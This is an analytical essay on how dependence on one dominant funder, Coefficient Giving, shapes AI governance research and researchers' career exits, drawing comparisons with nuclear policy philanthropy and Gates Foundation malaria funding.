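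Other accounts suggest that researchers worry at least as much about the officials they want to influence. After two years of meetings with policymakers, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, wrote in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that almost all the think tanks whose members spoke freely about existential risk in private obscured it in public. CeSIA itself once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake.

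Around ten civil society organizations prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. Most had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but their final text didn't name any specific risks. They feared that officials who disagreed about a risk would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, pressed the others to name the risks, and finally sent its own submission.

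*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* blamed credibility and status for these choices, and didn't describe a funder asking anyone to avoid the subject. It argued that status discourages advocacy because researchers can point to papers and citations, while "there is no h-index for minds changed". (An h-index measures how often other researchers cite someone's papers.) It did criticize funders for treating repeated messages as redundant, when policymakers may need to hear the same thing several times from different people. CeSIA, which does advocacy, would gain if funders took this advice, a conflict of interest that the paper acknowledges.

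Green-Lowe had noticed the same caution in Washington. Some groups that seemed to him to focus on catastrophic risks tried hard to look like mainstream think tanks, and others wanted to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. A researcher at one of these groups who leaves the word "extinction" out of a report may be worried about political attacks, which an outsider could easily mistake for fear of the funder.

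The clearest first-person account of people avoiding projects comes from a former OpenAI employee, who told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," the employee said, because few people want to spend months on something they may not be able to publish. The employee asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation. A governance researcher who joins a company to escape dependence on grants may therefore face tighter limits on topics than before.

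An article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, is evidence that grantees can choose to write critically about their funders. The article criticizes the close funding and social ties in AI safety and names Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. It argues that groupthink can pass for truth when funders and researchers live and work so close together, and that research gathers in a few small clusters as a result. One article can't show how Coefficient would react to a sustained campaign against it, but the editors evidently didn't think the subject was off limits.

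The article's best example of money drawing people to a topic comes from technical research. Interest has surged in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics who study language had taken up the topic because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. These academics already had relevant skills and could adopt the label with little effort. A policy researcher who describes an old interest in arms control as "AI governance" might be doing much the same.

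### How newcomers come to share the funder's interests

Many people adopt the field's priorities before they apply for a grant. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy study how this happens. They examine how online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions sustain what they call an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

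The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a campus group, reads a book about superintelligence, follows the online debates and chooses a career in reducing risks from AI. By the time such a student applies for a grant, they will probably agree with the grantmaker about which problems matter. They would not need to hide their real interests, because the community would already have helped form those interests.

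Ahmed and colleagues also discuss the FTX Future Fund, a large funder that drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune and gave widely to people and organizations in this community in 2022. The fund collapsed within a year, but they write that the community was "still going strong". If people had held these views only to get Bankman-Fried's money, many should have dropped them when it ran out. This is weak evidence about Coefficient, though, because Coefficient kept paying for similar work throughout.

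The study describes how a community sustains itself and doesn't compare people who received grants with people who were refused them, so it can't show how much the money matters. It also excluded researchers who study AI's present harms, who may face pressures of their own. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, the editors of the same special issue, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science. If they are right, comparing AI governance researchers with mainstream computer scientists would mean comparing two dependent groups.

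Coefficient Giving has measured part of its own influence on newcomers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by Coefficient's Asya Bergal, reports on surveys of people at AI companies and key AI safety organizations, and of promising people early in their careers. One section asked them to list the four most important influences on their career path, without suggesting answers. In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were the most common, named by 25%.

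Coefficient ran the surveys partly to find out whether its grants had worked, and by that measure 60% is impressive. The figure also suggests that the funder helps create its own future applicants. But the respondents were people who had stayed in the field or looked promising, so the results leave out people who attended a university group and then chose another career, such as banking. The questions were also about careers in general, so someone could credit a student group for their job without having taken any opinions from it.

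Coefficient's staff also openly advise people on what to work on. Bergal has argued that many people taking jobs at research organizations, including RAND and GovAI, would do more good by starting or joining groups that bring new people into the field. A researcher who is persuaded to change jobs has been influenced by a funder, but in the same way that a good article might influence anyone. Readers may still give the advice extra weight because they know Bergal's employer can fund the move.

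### Telling selection from influence

Researchers might work on the funder's preferred topics because they already agree with the funder, because the funder picks people who do, or because they adapt their plans to win grants. A commenter under T_W's post compared the funding of AI safety to a well-known theory about newspapers. Owners who hire journalists who sincerely share their outlook don't have to tell them what to write, so each journalist can truthfully say that nobody interferes even though the owner has shaped the newspaper.

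Grant records and publications could help separate these explanations, because they make different predictions about who works on what, and when.

| Main cause | Work before a first grant | After the funder opens a closed topic |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers already agree | Everyone, funded or refused, works on similar topics | Little changes |
| The funder selects people who agree | Funded applicants already work on its topics, while refused ones work on others | New people get jobs and existing researchers stay where they are |
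| Researchers adapt to win grants | Funded researchers worked on other topics | Existing researchers move to the new topic |

In October 2025, Good Ventures became open to more right-of-center work. This should have produced few new groups if proposals were scarcer than money, as Muehlhauser said, and more if the old limit had been deterring founders, as Habryka said. It is only a partial test, because Republicans had taken control of the federal government that January, which gave everyone in AI policy a new reason to work with conservatives. The same question would be easier to study in research on digital minds, which depends less on who is in power.

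Coefficient could run a better test with its own files. It could compare the two proposals of people who were refused a grant and later applied again. If their later proposals had moved toward Coefficient's published interests, and the later proposals of equally experienced people who applied elsewhere had not, the applicants were probably adapting. Coefficient could also follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant, since the two groups should be similar in ability. If those who missed out left AI governance while those who won continued with the work they had proposed, the funder's selection of applicants would explain more than applicants' adaptation to the funder.

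Researchers' choices after they become financially secure would also be informative. Someone who continues the same project after getting tenure or an inheritance probably wanted to do it all along. If many researchers instead turned to lobbying, or to subjects that Good Ventures had declined to fund, their earlier choices would look more like concessions to their funder. Even then, some might have waited for other reasons, such as needing a reputation before a senator's staff would meet with them.

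## Can a researcher leave the funder's network?

A researcher who no longer wants to depend on Coefficient Giving could move to an AI company, a government agency, a university, a think tank with other donors or a project funded by another foundation, or leave the field. Data on these options are patchy, especially on how many jobs exist. An experienced researcher can probably leave the network but may have to give up income, freedom to publish or work on AI governance. A junior researcher may run out of money or time before finding another position.

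### AI companies

AI companies pay the most. A few of Coefficient's sought-after recruits could earn millions there, but an ordinary policy researcher would earn far less. The jobs are also scarce. In the 2025 count of the field, only 20 people worked in non-technical AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the count probably missed some of the companies' policy staff.

Governance researchers at a company study how to constrain their employer's products, and the employer may try to control what they say even after they leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and expected this to cost him about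 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI backed down within days. It promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also banned criticism. It said it was removing these terms and wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

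The end of these bans matters most to people who have left. Current staff still need the company's approval to publish, and the former OpenAI employee who spoke to Transformer described how this affects their choice of projects. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely. Whistleblower laws would not have given him that freedom, because they protect people who report dangers or crimes and don't require an employer to release a policy paper.

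Companies' published research gives some idea of which subjects their staff avoid. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas where deployed AI products could do serious harm. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper.

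The table gives the number of papers in each area, with their share of all the group's papers on generative AI.

| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Disclosure and audits | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
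| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers covered at least one of these areas. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of products in use, and they blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. The table supports them on medicine and misinformation, where the universities' share is almost three times as large. But companies gave more attention than universities to accuracy, and about the same to persuasion and audits, subjects that could embarrass them. Universities may neglect these subjects because the companies hold most of the data on how people use their products.

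The study is only indirect evidence about policy researchers. Its definition of "governance" mostly covers research on making AI systems safe and reliable, and few of the papers are likely to concern laws or institutions. The data also can't include papers that a company chose not to publish.

### Government

In the 2025 count, 85 people worked at the EU's AI Office and the British and American AI institutes. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). At $200,000 per employee, its whole budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing power.

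Congress has even fewer specialist posts. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* that no member of the House seemed to employ anyone to work only on AI, though Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first such person.

Federal pay is good by most standards. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a 2026 job at the White House budget office, leading a team on federal AI policy and paying $169,279. But a former White House technology official has complained that private labs lure experts away with much higher wages, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

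Government jobs can also disappear quickly. Bennett (2025) reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that the Biden administration recruited more than 200 AI experts, and that most of them were gone by April 2025, three months after Donald Trump returned to office.

Government work may limit a researcher's freedom to publish. The American institute has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the arrangement could lead officials to alter or suppress the institute's findings, while others think it could bring the institute more influence and money.

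Many people enter government through a fellowship. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026) lists the terms for the 2027 Horizon fellows, who work for up to two years in federal agencies, Congress or think tanks. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience and no doctorate, earn $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Fellows with more experience or a doctorate earn $130,000, and senior fellows earn at least $190,000. All fellows also get $17,000 in place of benefits.

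Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government. The policy roles may include jobs at think tanks that Coefficient supports, so the share who left the funder's network could be much lower. The fellowship is also tied to the network through Good Ventures, which gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Fellows stop depending on that money once an agency or a member of Congress pays their salary.

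### Universities, think tanks and other foundations

Tenure gives a researcher the best protection for unpopular views, but few people can get it. Universities normally expect a doctorate and journal articles, then several more years of research before deciding on tenure. Nobody seems to have counted the permanent posts in AI governance. The 300 or so people who list the subject on Google Scholar probably include many students and people who work outside universities.

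Outside funders pay for some university jobs. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Georgetown's CSET got almost all of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

Established think tanks have a similar problem. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive. RAND told Politico that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET said that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. Such rules can protect a report from interference, but they don't provide new funding when a grant ends.

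Other foundations do fund some researchers. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study by Strauss and colleagues, which came from a project at the Social Science Research Council. But that project concerns the harms of commercial products, and the study criticizes research that puts existential risk first. A specialist in catastrophic risk might have to change subjects, or persuade people who distrust the field, to get similar funding. Newer philanthropic funders could make either step less necessary.

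### Starting again outside the field

An AI governance researcher's skills are partly general and partly specific to the field. A researcher who can write clear memos and understand legislation could use those skills in health or energy policy. Knowing which grantmakers care about chip exports, or how each AI company's safety policy defines a dangerous model, is worth much less there. Economists call this field-specific knowledge specific human capital, and workers who have a lot of it lose income when they move to another field.

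Publications may lose value too. Suppose a researcher has spent four years writing reports for a think tank's website. Colleagues in AI governance know which reports changed a bill, but an economics department may not count any of them as publications. The researcher's referees are also unknown outside the field, so an employer elsewhere can't tell how much weight to give their praise.

People who had another profession first can leave more easily. Horizon says it has helped engineers, lawyers and doctors move into public service, and most of them could probably return to their old work. Someone who went straight from a student AI safety group to a fellowship and then a think tank has no earlier profession to return to, and would compete for jobs elsewhere with people who have broader experience.

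### People who can't wait

Published acceptance rates for AI governance jobs are hard to find. Some people who advise newcomers have complained that career advice gives newcomers unrealistic hopes, and have urged fellowships to publish how many applicants they reject. Others expect more funding to create more jobs, though organizations may struggle to grow quickly even with the money.

Getting into Horizon is harder than finding a placement afterward. Applicants go through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a paid work test, and the reference checks favor people who already know someone in the field. Nearly all of those accepted find a placement, and most get several offers.

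The process is also slow. Applications for 2027 closed on August 30, 2026. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November, train the fellows part-time from January to March, and match them with employers in April and May. It starts paying their salaries when the placements begin, typically in the summer, so successful applicants need another income for most of a year.

If a junior researcher on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, lost a one-year contract at a nonprofit in October 2026, they would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor. The next Horizon fellows wouldn't start work for at least six months, and most federal jobs require citizenship. AI companies can hire only a limited number of new H-1B workers each year, while universities and many nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the limit. The quickest legal option may therefore be another nonprofit,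 quite possibly one with the same funder.

A tenured professor who loses a grant keeps their salary and may lose only an assistant and some research time. A senior researcher without tenure who has $200,000 in savings and spends $80,000 a year can look for work for two and a half years. Horizon also runs a faster program for people with policy experience.

### When a past grant becomes a political liability

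Past association with the funder could also make it harder to leave its network, especially for a government job. That association became a public controversy in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's money paid Horizon fellows in the offices of senators working on AI laws. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because fellows could help write laws in which their funder had an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows.

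Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policy and didn't select fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Open Philanthropy had described the program more ambiguously in 2022, writing that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" but that it didn't expect them to hold any particular worldview.

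Horizon continued to place fellows after the controversy. In an article critical of the program, the Washington Examiner reported that by November 2025 Horizon had placed fellows in the offices of nine Republicans and six Democrats, and that many of the fellows had received job offers afterwards. Some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI, which makes it harder to treat them all as the funder's representatives.

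The attacks became more direct in October 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, questioned the motives of groups that promote AI safety. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that some of those groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Sacks accused organizations linked to the movement of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, described Coefficient as linked to the movement. Effective altruism also has critics on the left, such as Gyauch-Lewis (2026), who argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that it gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for oligarchy.

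The clearest case of a researcher losing a government job over a past association involves an AI company. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the American AI institute, then removed him after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that the department had decided to move in another direction. The Washington Post reported, according to a summary by the government technology news site MeriTalk, that the White House had realized Burns used to work for Anthropic. If that is why he was removed, working for an AI company, the best-paid way out of the nonprofit network, can make it harder to leave for government.

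There seems to be no comparable public case of an official rejecting someone because Coefficient had paid their salary. But reporters do trace such links years later. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Georgetown paid Ben Buchanan of CSET while he worked for the government, which reimbursed the university, and that CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy. Conservative groups sometimes face this scrutiny too. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the early funding of Humans First, which campaigns on AI among conservatives, to Open Philanthropy.

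How much an association with effective altruism hurts a candidate probably depends on the job. A political appointee needs the approval of a White House that is hostile to effective altruism, while a member of Congress can choose staff for other reasons. A month after the September attacks, Moran announced his plan to hire an AI specialist. Many voters share his concern about AI. In a poll cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Horizon's figures on its alumni predate the attacks, so the spring 2027 matching round will be a better test of whether the association now puts employers off.

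A researcher can't remove the association by breaking with the funder, since the old job stays on the résumé.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, explains how the chance to leave an organization affects criticism of it. When an organization gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). An easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality may leave first. But complaints carry more weight if the organization knows that the person complaining could leave.

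If a researcher with a university offer tells a grantmaker that a program is badly designed, the grantmaker knows that ignoring the complaint may mean losing the researcher. A researcher without an offer lacks this leverage and also has more to lose by speaking up, as in the earlier model of the publication decision.

Hirschman also thought that people who can't leave may complain more, because they have no other way to improve things. Whether a lack of exits makes researchers complain more or keeps them quiet depends on whether complaining is safe. A citizen with secure rights can criticize the government for decades without being expelled, but a think tank may need a new grant every two years. Researchers who can't leave have the strongest reason to want the funder to improve, but also the most to fear from saying so. If they were sure they wouldn't lose their jobs for criticizing the funder,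 being unable to leave might lead them to criticize it more.

Better job options outside the network could also lead some of the funder's best critics to leave. A lawyer or engineer who can easily find other work risks less by arguing with a grantmaker, but can also avoid the argument by taking a job at a company. They would then have little reason to keep trying to improve a funder that no longer pays them.

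In Hirschman's theory, loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and gives them a reason to try voice. *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique, appears to show this kind of loyalty, since it aimed to reform the movement. But Hirschman also saw that people may stay, and soften their objections, because they think the organization would do more harm without them. He discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but didn't resign. An AI governance researcher may feel this pressure to stay strongly, because quitting the field wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe that bad policy failed to prevent.

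Even a tenured researcher with no fear for their job may therefore keep quiet out of loyalty to the mission. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, and that Coefficient pays for much of the work to prevent it, may decide not to publish a fair criticism that Sacks could quote the next day.

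## What happened in other small fields with one dominant funder?

Research on nuclear weapons policy and research on malaria have each depended heavily on one foundation. Nuclear policy is the closer parallel to AI governance, because it is a small field in which think tanks and university centers advise governments on how to prevent a catastrophe. Its largest philanthropic funder has already left, which shows what can happen to the people such a funder supports. Foreign policy think tanks that take money from arms companies and governments have many donors rather than one, but a detailed study of them includes interviews with both the analysts and their funders.

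### MacArthur's exit from nuclear policy

The MacArthur Foundation funded work on nuclear risks for about 40 years. Its *Nuclear Challenges* page lists $460 million in funding over three decades, followed by $100 million between 2015 and 2020. The foundation's share of the field's funding probably grew as other donors withdrew. An opinion piece in The Hill lists the Ford, Rockefeller and Hewlett foundations among those that had already lost faith in the work.

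MacArthur estimated that it supplied around 45% of philanthropic funding for nonprofits working on nuclear issues. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used data from a network of peace and security funders that its author, Alexandra Toma, led. It put MacArthur's giving at about $15 million of the $47 million that private donors spent each year, or 32%. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* put MacArthur's giving at around $20 million, which would make the share 38% if other donors gave the same $32 million. All these estimates are well below Coefficient's 72% of AI safety philanthropy in 2025.

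MacArthur left the nuclear field because it expected to miss its target. From 2015 its nuclear program was one of its "Big Bets", time-limited efforts to bring about a large change. The goal was to stop countries from producing material usable in nuclear weapons and to eliminate existing stocks. The foundation hired consultants to measure progress, and their report, *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), covered 228 grants to 88 organizations. The consultants credited grantees with developing credible policy ideas, keeping governments talking to each other, and contributing to decisions such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But they saw no "line of sight" to a global agreement on weapons material by 2030. One likely reason, outside the grantees' control, was that several nuclear treaties had collapsed and the first Trump administration doubted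 the value of such agreements.

MacArthur told its grantees in February 2021 that it was leaving. It spent about $30 million on final grants over the next three years, and the program ended in 2024.

Some grantees thought the foundation had set the wrong test. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said experts had been trying to limit weapons material since the 1960s, so it could be unrealistic to expect a transformation in five to ten years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why the board hadn't simply changed the goal. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, argued that every year without a terrible outcome is a success for this kind of grant. Krepon's test is hard for a foundation to use, because a donor can't tell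 whether the grantees prevented a disaster or none was coming that year.

The grantees therefore lost their largest funder after a review that praised much of their work, and apparently without having offended anyone. The program had also lost an advocate inside the foundation when Emma Belcher, who had led it for nearly a decade, left in 2020 for the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear grantmaker. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, had started only in 2019. A good relationship with a grantmaker protects a researcher while the funder stays in the field, but protects them much less when the board reconsiders the whole field.

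Earlier, when it changed strategy in 2017, MacArthur had also stopped funding work on a smaller topic, security between India and Pakistan, which it had supported under a previous program.

Palfrey defended ending programs, arguing that a foundation that never does so can't change with the times or support a more diverse set of grantees. Ending programs may help people outside a foundation's network, even though those inside it lose their funding.

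### After the money ended

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) examined the final grants, drawing on 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. About half the interviews were with grantees, and the rest were with outsiders such as nuclear experts and other funders. The interviewers worked for MacArthur's evaluation contractor, so some grantees may have been guarded, though they had less to lose because the program was ending.

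The largest set of final grants, $12.8 million, went to ten organizations that MacArthur considered essential to the field. All ten tried to raise money elsewhere, and nearly half found at least some replacement funding. Most doubted they could carry on as before. A couple thought their organization or the field was in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident.

These organizations were well placed to adjust because they were established, had about three years' notice, and could spend their final MacArthur grants flexibly. If fewer than half of them could find replacement money, smaller groups that lost a dominant funder suddenly would probably do worse.

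MacArthur gave another $5.5 million to 13 organizations to bring new people into the field, including young people, women and people of color. A few grantees noticed that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluation includes no count of these departures, and newcomers often go first when an organization shrinks. Still, the observation suggests that a funder can bring people into a career and then, by leaving, make that career harder to sustain. AI governance has the same weakness, since the funder that supports many of its jobs also supports programs that recruit and train newcomers.

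Toma had predicted with "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. The evaluation gives this worry some support but didn't measure how many people left. New money also replaced part of what MacArthur had given. Longview Philanthropy, also a large funder of AI safety, planned to spend around $10 million a year on nuclear security, so Toma expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year after 2023. Carnegie Corporation of New York, another major nuclear funder, kept funding the field. Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) announced support for 20 organizations. The grants total a little over half of what Toma estimated MacArthur had given in a typical year.

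Carl Robichaud, who helped lead the nuclear program at Longview, the new funder, had previously handled nuclear grants at Carnegie, just as Belcher had moved from MacArthur to Ploughshares. A researcher who falls out with a grantmaker may meet the same person again at the next foundation. A small field can therefore have fewer independent judges than foundations.

How much an organization suffered depended on its budget. In July 2021 John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to supporters with "considerable urgency" about the loss of MacArthur's funding (Tierney 2021, *'A big blow'*). By early 2024 he told Inside Philanthropy that the center was very stable and would adjust. He was also keeping in touch with MacArthur in the hope that it might return.

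The grantees who spoke to Inside Philanthropy were all grateful to MacArthur, including those who thought it had made a mistake. Much of this gratitude was probably sincere, since they described flexible grants and a considerate exit. But Palfrey had said that some of the foundation's grantees would receive money under future programs, so researchers can have a reason to stay polite even after a funder announces it is leaving.

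### The donors behind 45 think tanks

In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, nuclear policy researchers at Sciences Po, investigated a different kind of dependence. Other scholars had claimed that institutions get money and influence if they support the existing nuclear order and lose out if they question it. Egeland and Pelopidas looked for evidence in think tanks' donor lists and in interviews.

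They took the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defense think tanks from a University of Pennsylvania ranking. Many appeared in both categories, so there were 53 different think tanks. They dropped seven that published too little about their funding and one that focused on corruption, which left 45.

They then searched the donor lists for companies that build or maintain nuclear-weapon systems, such as Lockheed Martin and Airbus, and for governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, the threat to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. They counted 39 of these governments, many of which have no nuclear weapons and rely on an ally's.

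Of the 45 think tanks, 58% listed money from the companies and 91% from the governments. Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that every think tank had taken money from at least one of the two. But they also report that 56% took money from both, which implies that only about 93% took money from at least one.

The percentages measure how common this money is but not how much anyone depends on it, since a small donation counts the same as a large one. In the 2018 fiscal year, the Center for Strategic and International Studies received between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 of the companies, while Brookings received between $310,000 and $625,000 from four. RAND received more than $250 million from the US government. Open Philanthropy has funded AI governance work at both RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, so some AI researchers there have colleagues who depend on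 companies or the US government instead.

### Censorship, self-censorship and filtering

To learn whether the money affected the work, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank staff and four people who had managed grants. Two of the grant managers had worked for governments, one for an arms company and one for a foundation. The sample was small, and some interviewees referred the researchers to others, so the interviews can show how donors exert influence but not how often.

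Egeland and Pelopidas, in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, summarize three mechanisms. The most direct is censorship, in which a donor, or a director acting on the donor's behalf, suppresses work that could harm the donor's interests. One senior researcher resigned after a director canceled an entire project and said its main funder had applied pressure. Managers told an early-career analyst to avoid the analyst's own area of expertise because a large funder found it controversial.

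The most serious account came from a former employee of a think tank that had been questioning nuclear deterrence. Its largest donor was a government that relied on an ally's nuclear weapons. When the government suddenly withdrew its money, the think tank went bankrupt. The former employee, who had since spoken to people inside the ministry, said the decision was "unquestionably done for political reasons". Nobody can check the story, because the former employee, the think tank and the government are all anonymous. But the former employee had at least heard from the funder's side, which people who suspect retaliation in AI governance have rarely managed to do.

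Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it. When asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, one analyst answered "all the time". Another said, "you work for the funders".

Funders' staff confirmed that the analysts had reason to worry. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said that the ability to refuse future grants was "the main deterrent we have". The arms company's manager hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests, and admitted having little interest in their research. Open Philanthropy staff, by contrast, publicly promised that disagreement was fine. Similar fear among researchers could therefore be justified in one field and exaggerated in the other.

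The analysts disagreed about whether having several donors helped. One thought that trying to please donors with conflicting interests produced bland reports, while another felt freer with more donors. An analyst at an institute with close ties to its main funder took some comfort from knowing that the funder couldn't easily withdraw its money.

The third mechanism is perspective filtering, in which funders support people who already share their views, much as a newspaper owner hires like-minded journalists. Governments that rely on deterrence give money to institutes that already favor it, so critics of deterrence struggle to find jobs, and newcomers learn the subject from the people who remain. One interviewee argued that funders don't need to supply the answers if they decide which questions get asked.

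Funders can filter topics in the same way. Egeland and Pelopidas cite historical research showing that NATO administrators agreed in the 1980s to stall funding for studies of nuclear winter, the severe cooling that might follow a nuclear war. Scientists hadn't yet settled whether it would happen, so more research would have been especially useful then.

Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that filtering was the most important of the three, and that donors rarely pressed analysts to change their conclusions. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct, because analysts can describe a canceled project but can't report the views of people who were never hired. The best test would compare the publications of think tanks that take this money with those of similar ones that don't, but almost every think tank in the sample took it.

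In its final grants, MacArthur spent $4.3 million on research meant to challenge nuclear deterrence theory. One interviewee had said that nobody would fund such work. Some of the money went to Chatham House, a London think tank that had also taken money from weapons companies. In this case a large foundation was widening the range of views, and Egeland and Pelopidas expected its departure to give arms companies and governments more relative influence.

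Their study also shows that researchers can censor themselves without a dominant funder. Lockheed Martin gave to more of the think tanks than any other company, but it appeared on only 14 of the 45 donor lists. Additional funders protect dissent only if at least some of them would support the dissenting view. An analyst could move from one donor to another, but a critic of deterrence gained little from this if all the donors wanted to keep nuclear weapons.

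### The Gates Foundation and the malaria "cartel"

In the late 1990s the world spent as little as $84 million a year on malaria research. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation put about $1.2 billion into the field between 2000 and early 2008, according to the New York Times report *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008).

The Gates Foundation's share of malaria research spending is uncertain. Cascade PBS's *The Lancet critique gates foundation on mark* (2009) reported that annual research spending had tripled, which would make it about $250 million. The foundation's $1.2 billion averages $150 million a year, or 60% of that. The true share may be lower because, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*, some of the $1.2 billion paid for fighting malaria in the field rather than for research.

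Arata Kochi, who ran the malaria program at the World Health Organization (WHO), complained about the foundation's dominance in a memo to the WHO's director general in late 2007. The New York Times obtained the memo and reported on it the following February. Kochi accepted that the foundation's money was crucial but wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'". He wrote that their research funding was linked, so each had "a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others", and that independent reviews were becoming hard to get.

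This problem can arise even if no scientist fears the foundation. Suppose five laboratories work on parts of one large program. A scientist at one of them reviews a proposal from another and knows that a harsh report could damage the program that pays them both. The scientist may review the proposal leniently without being told to. As more of the best laboratories join the program, fewer qualified outsiders are left to review proposals.

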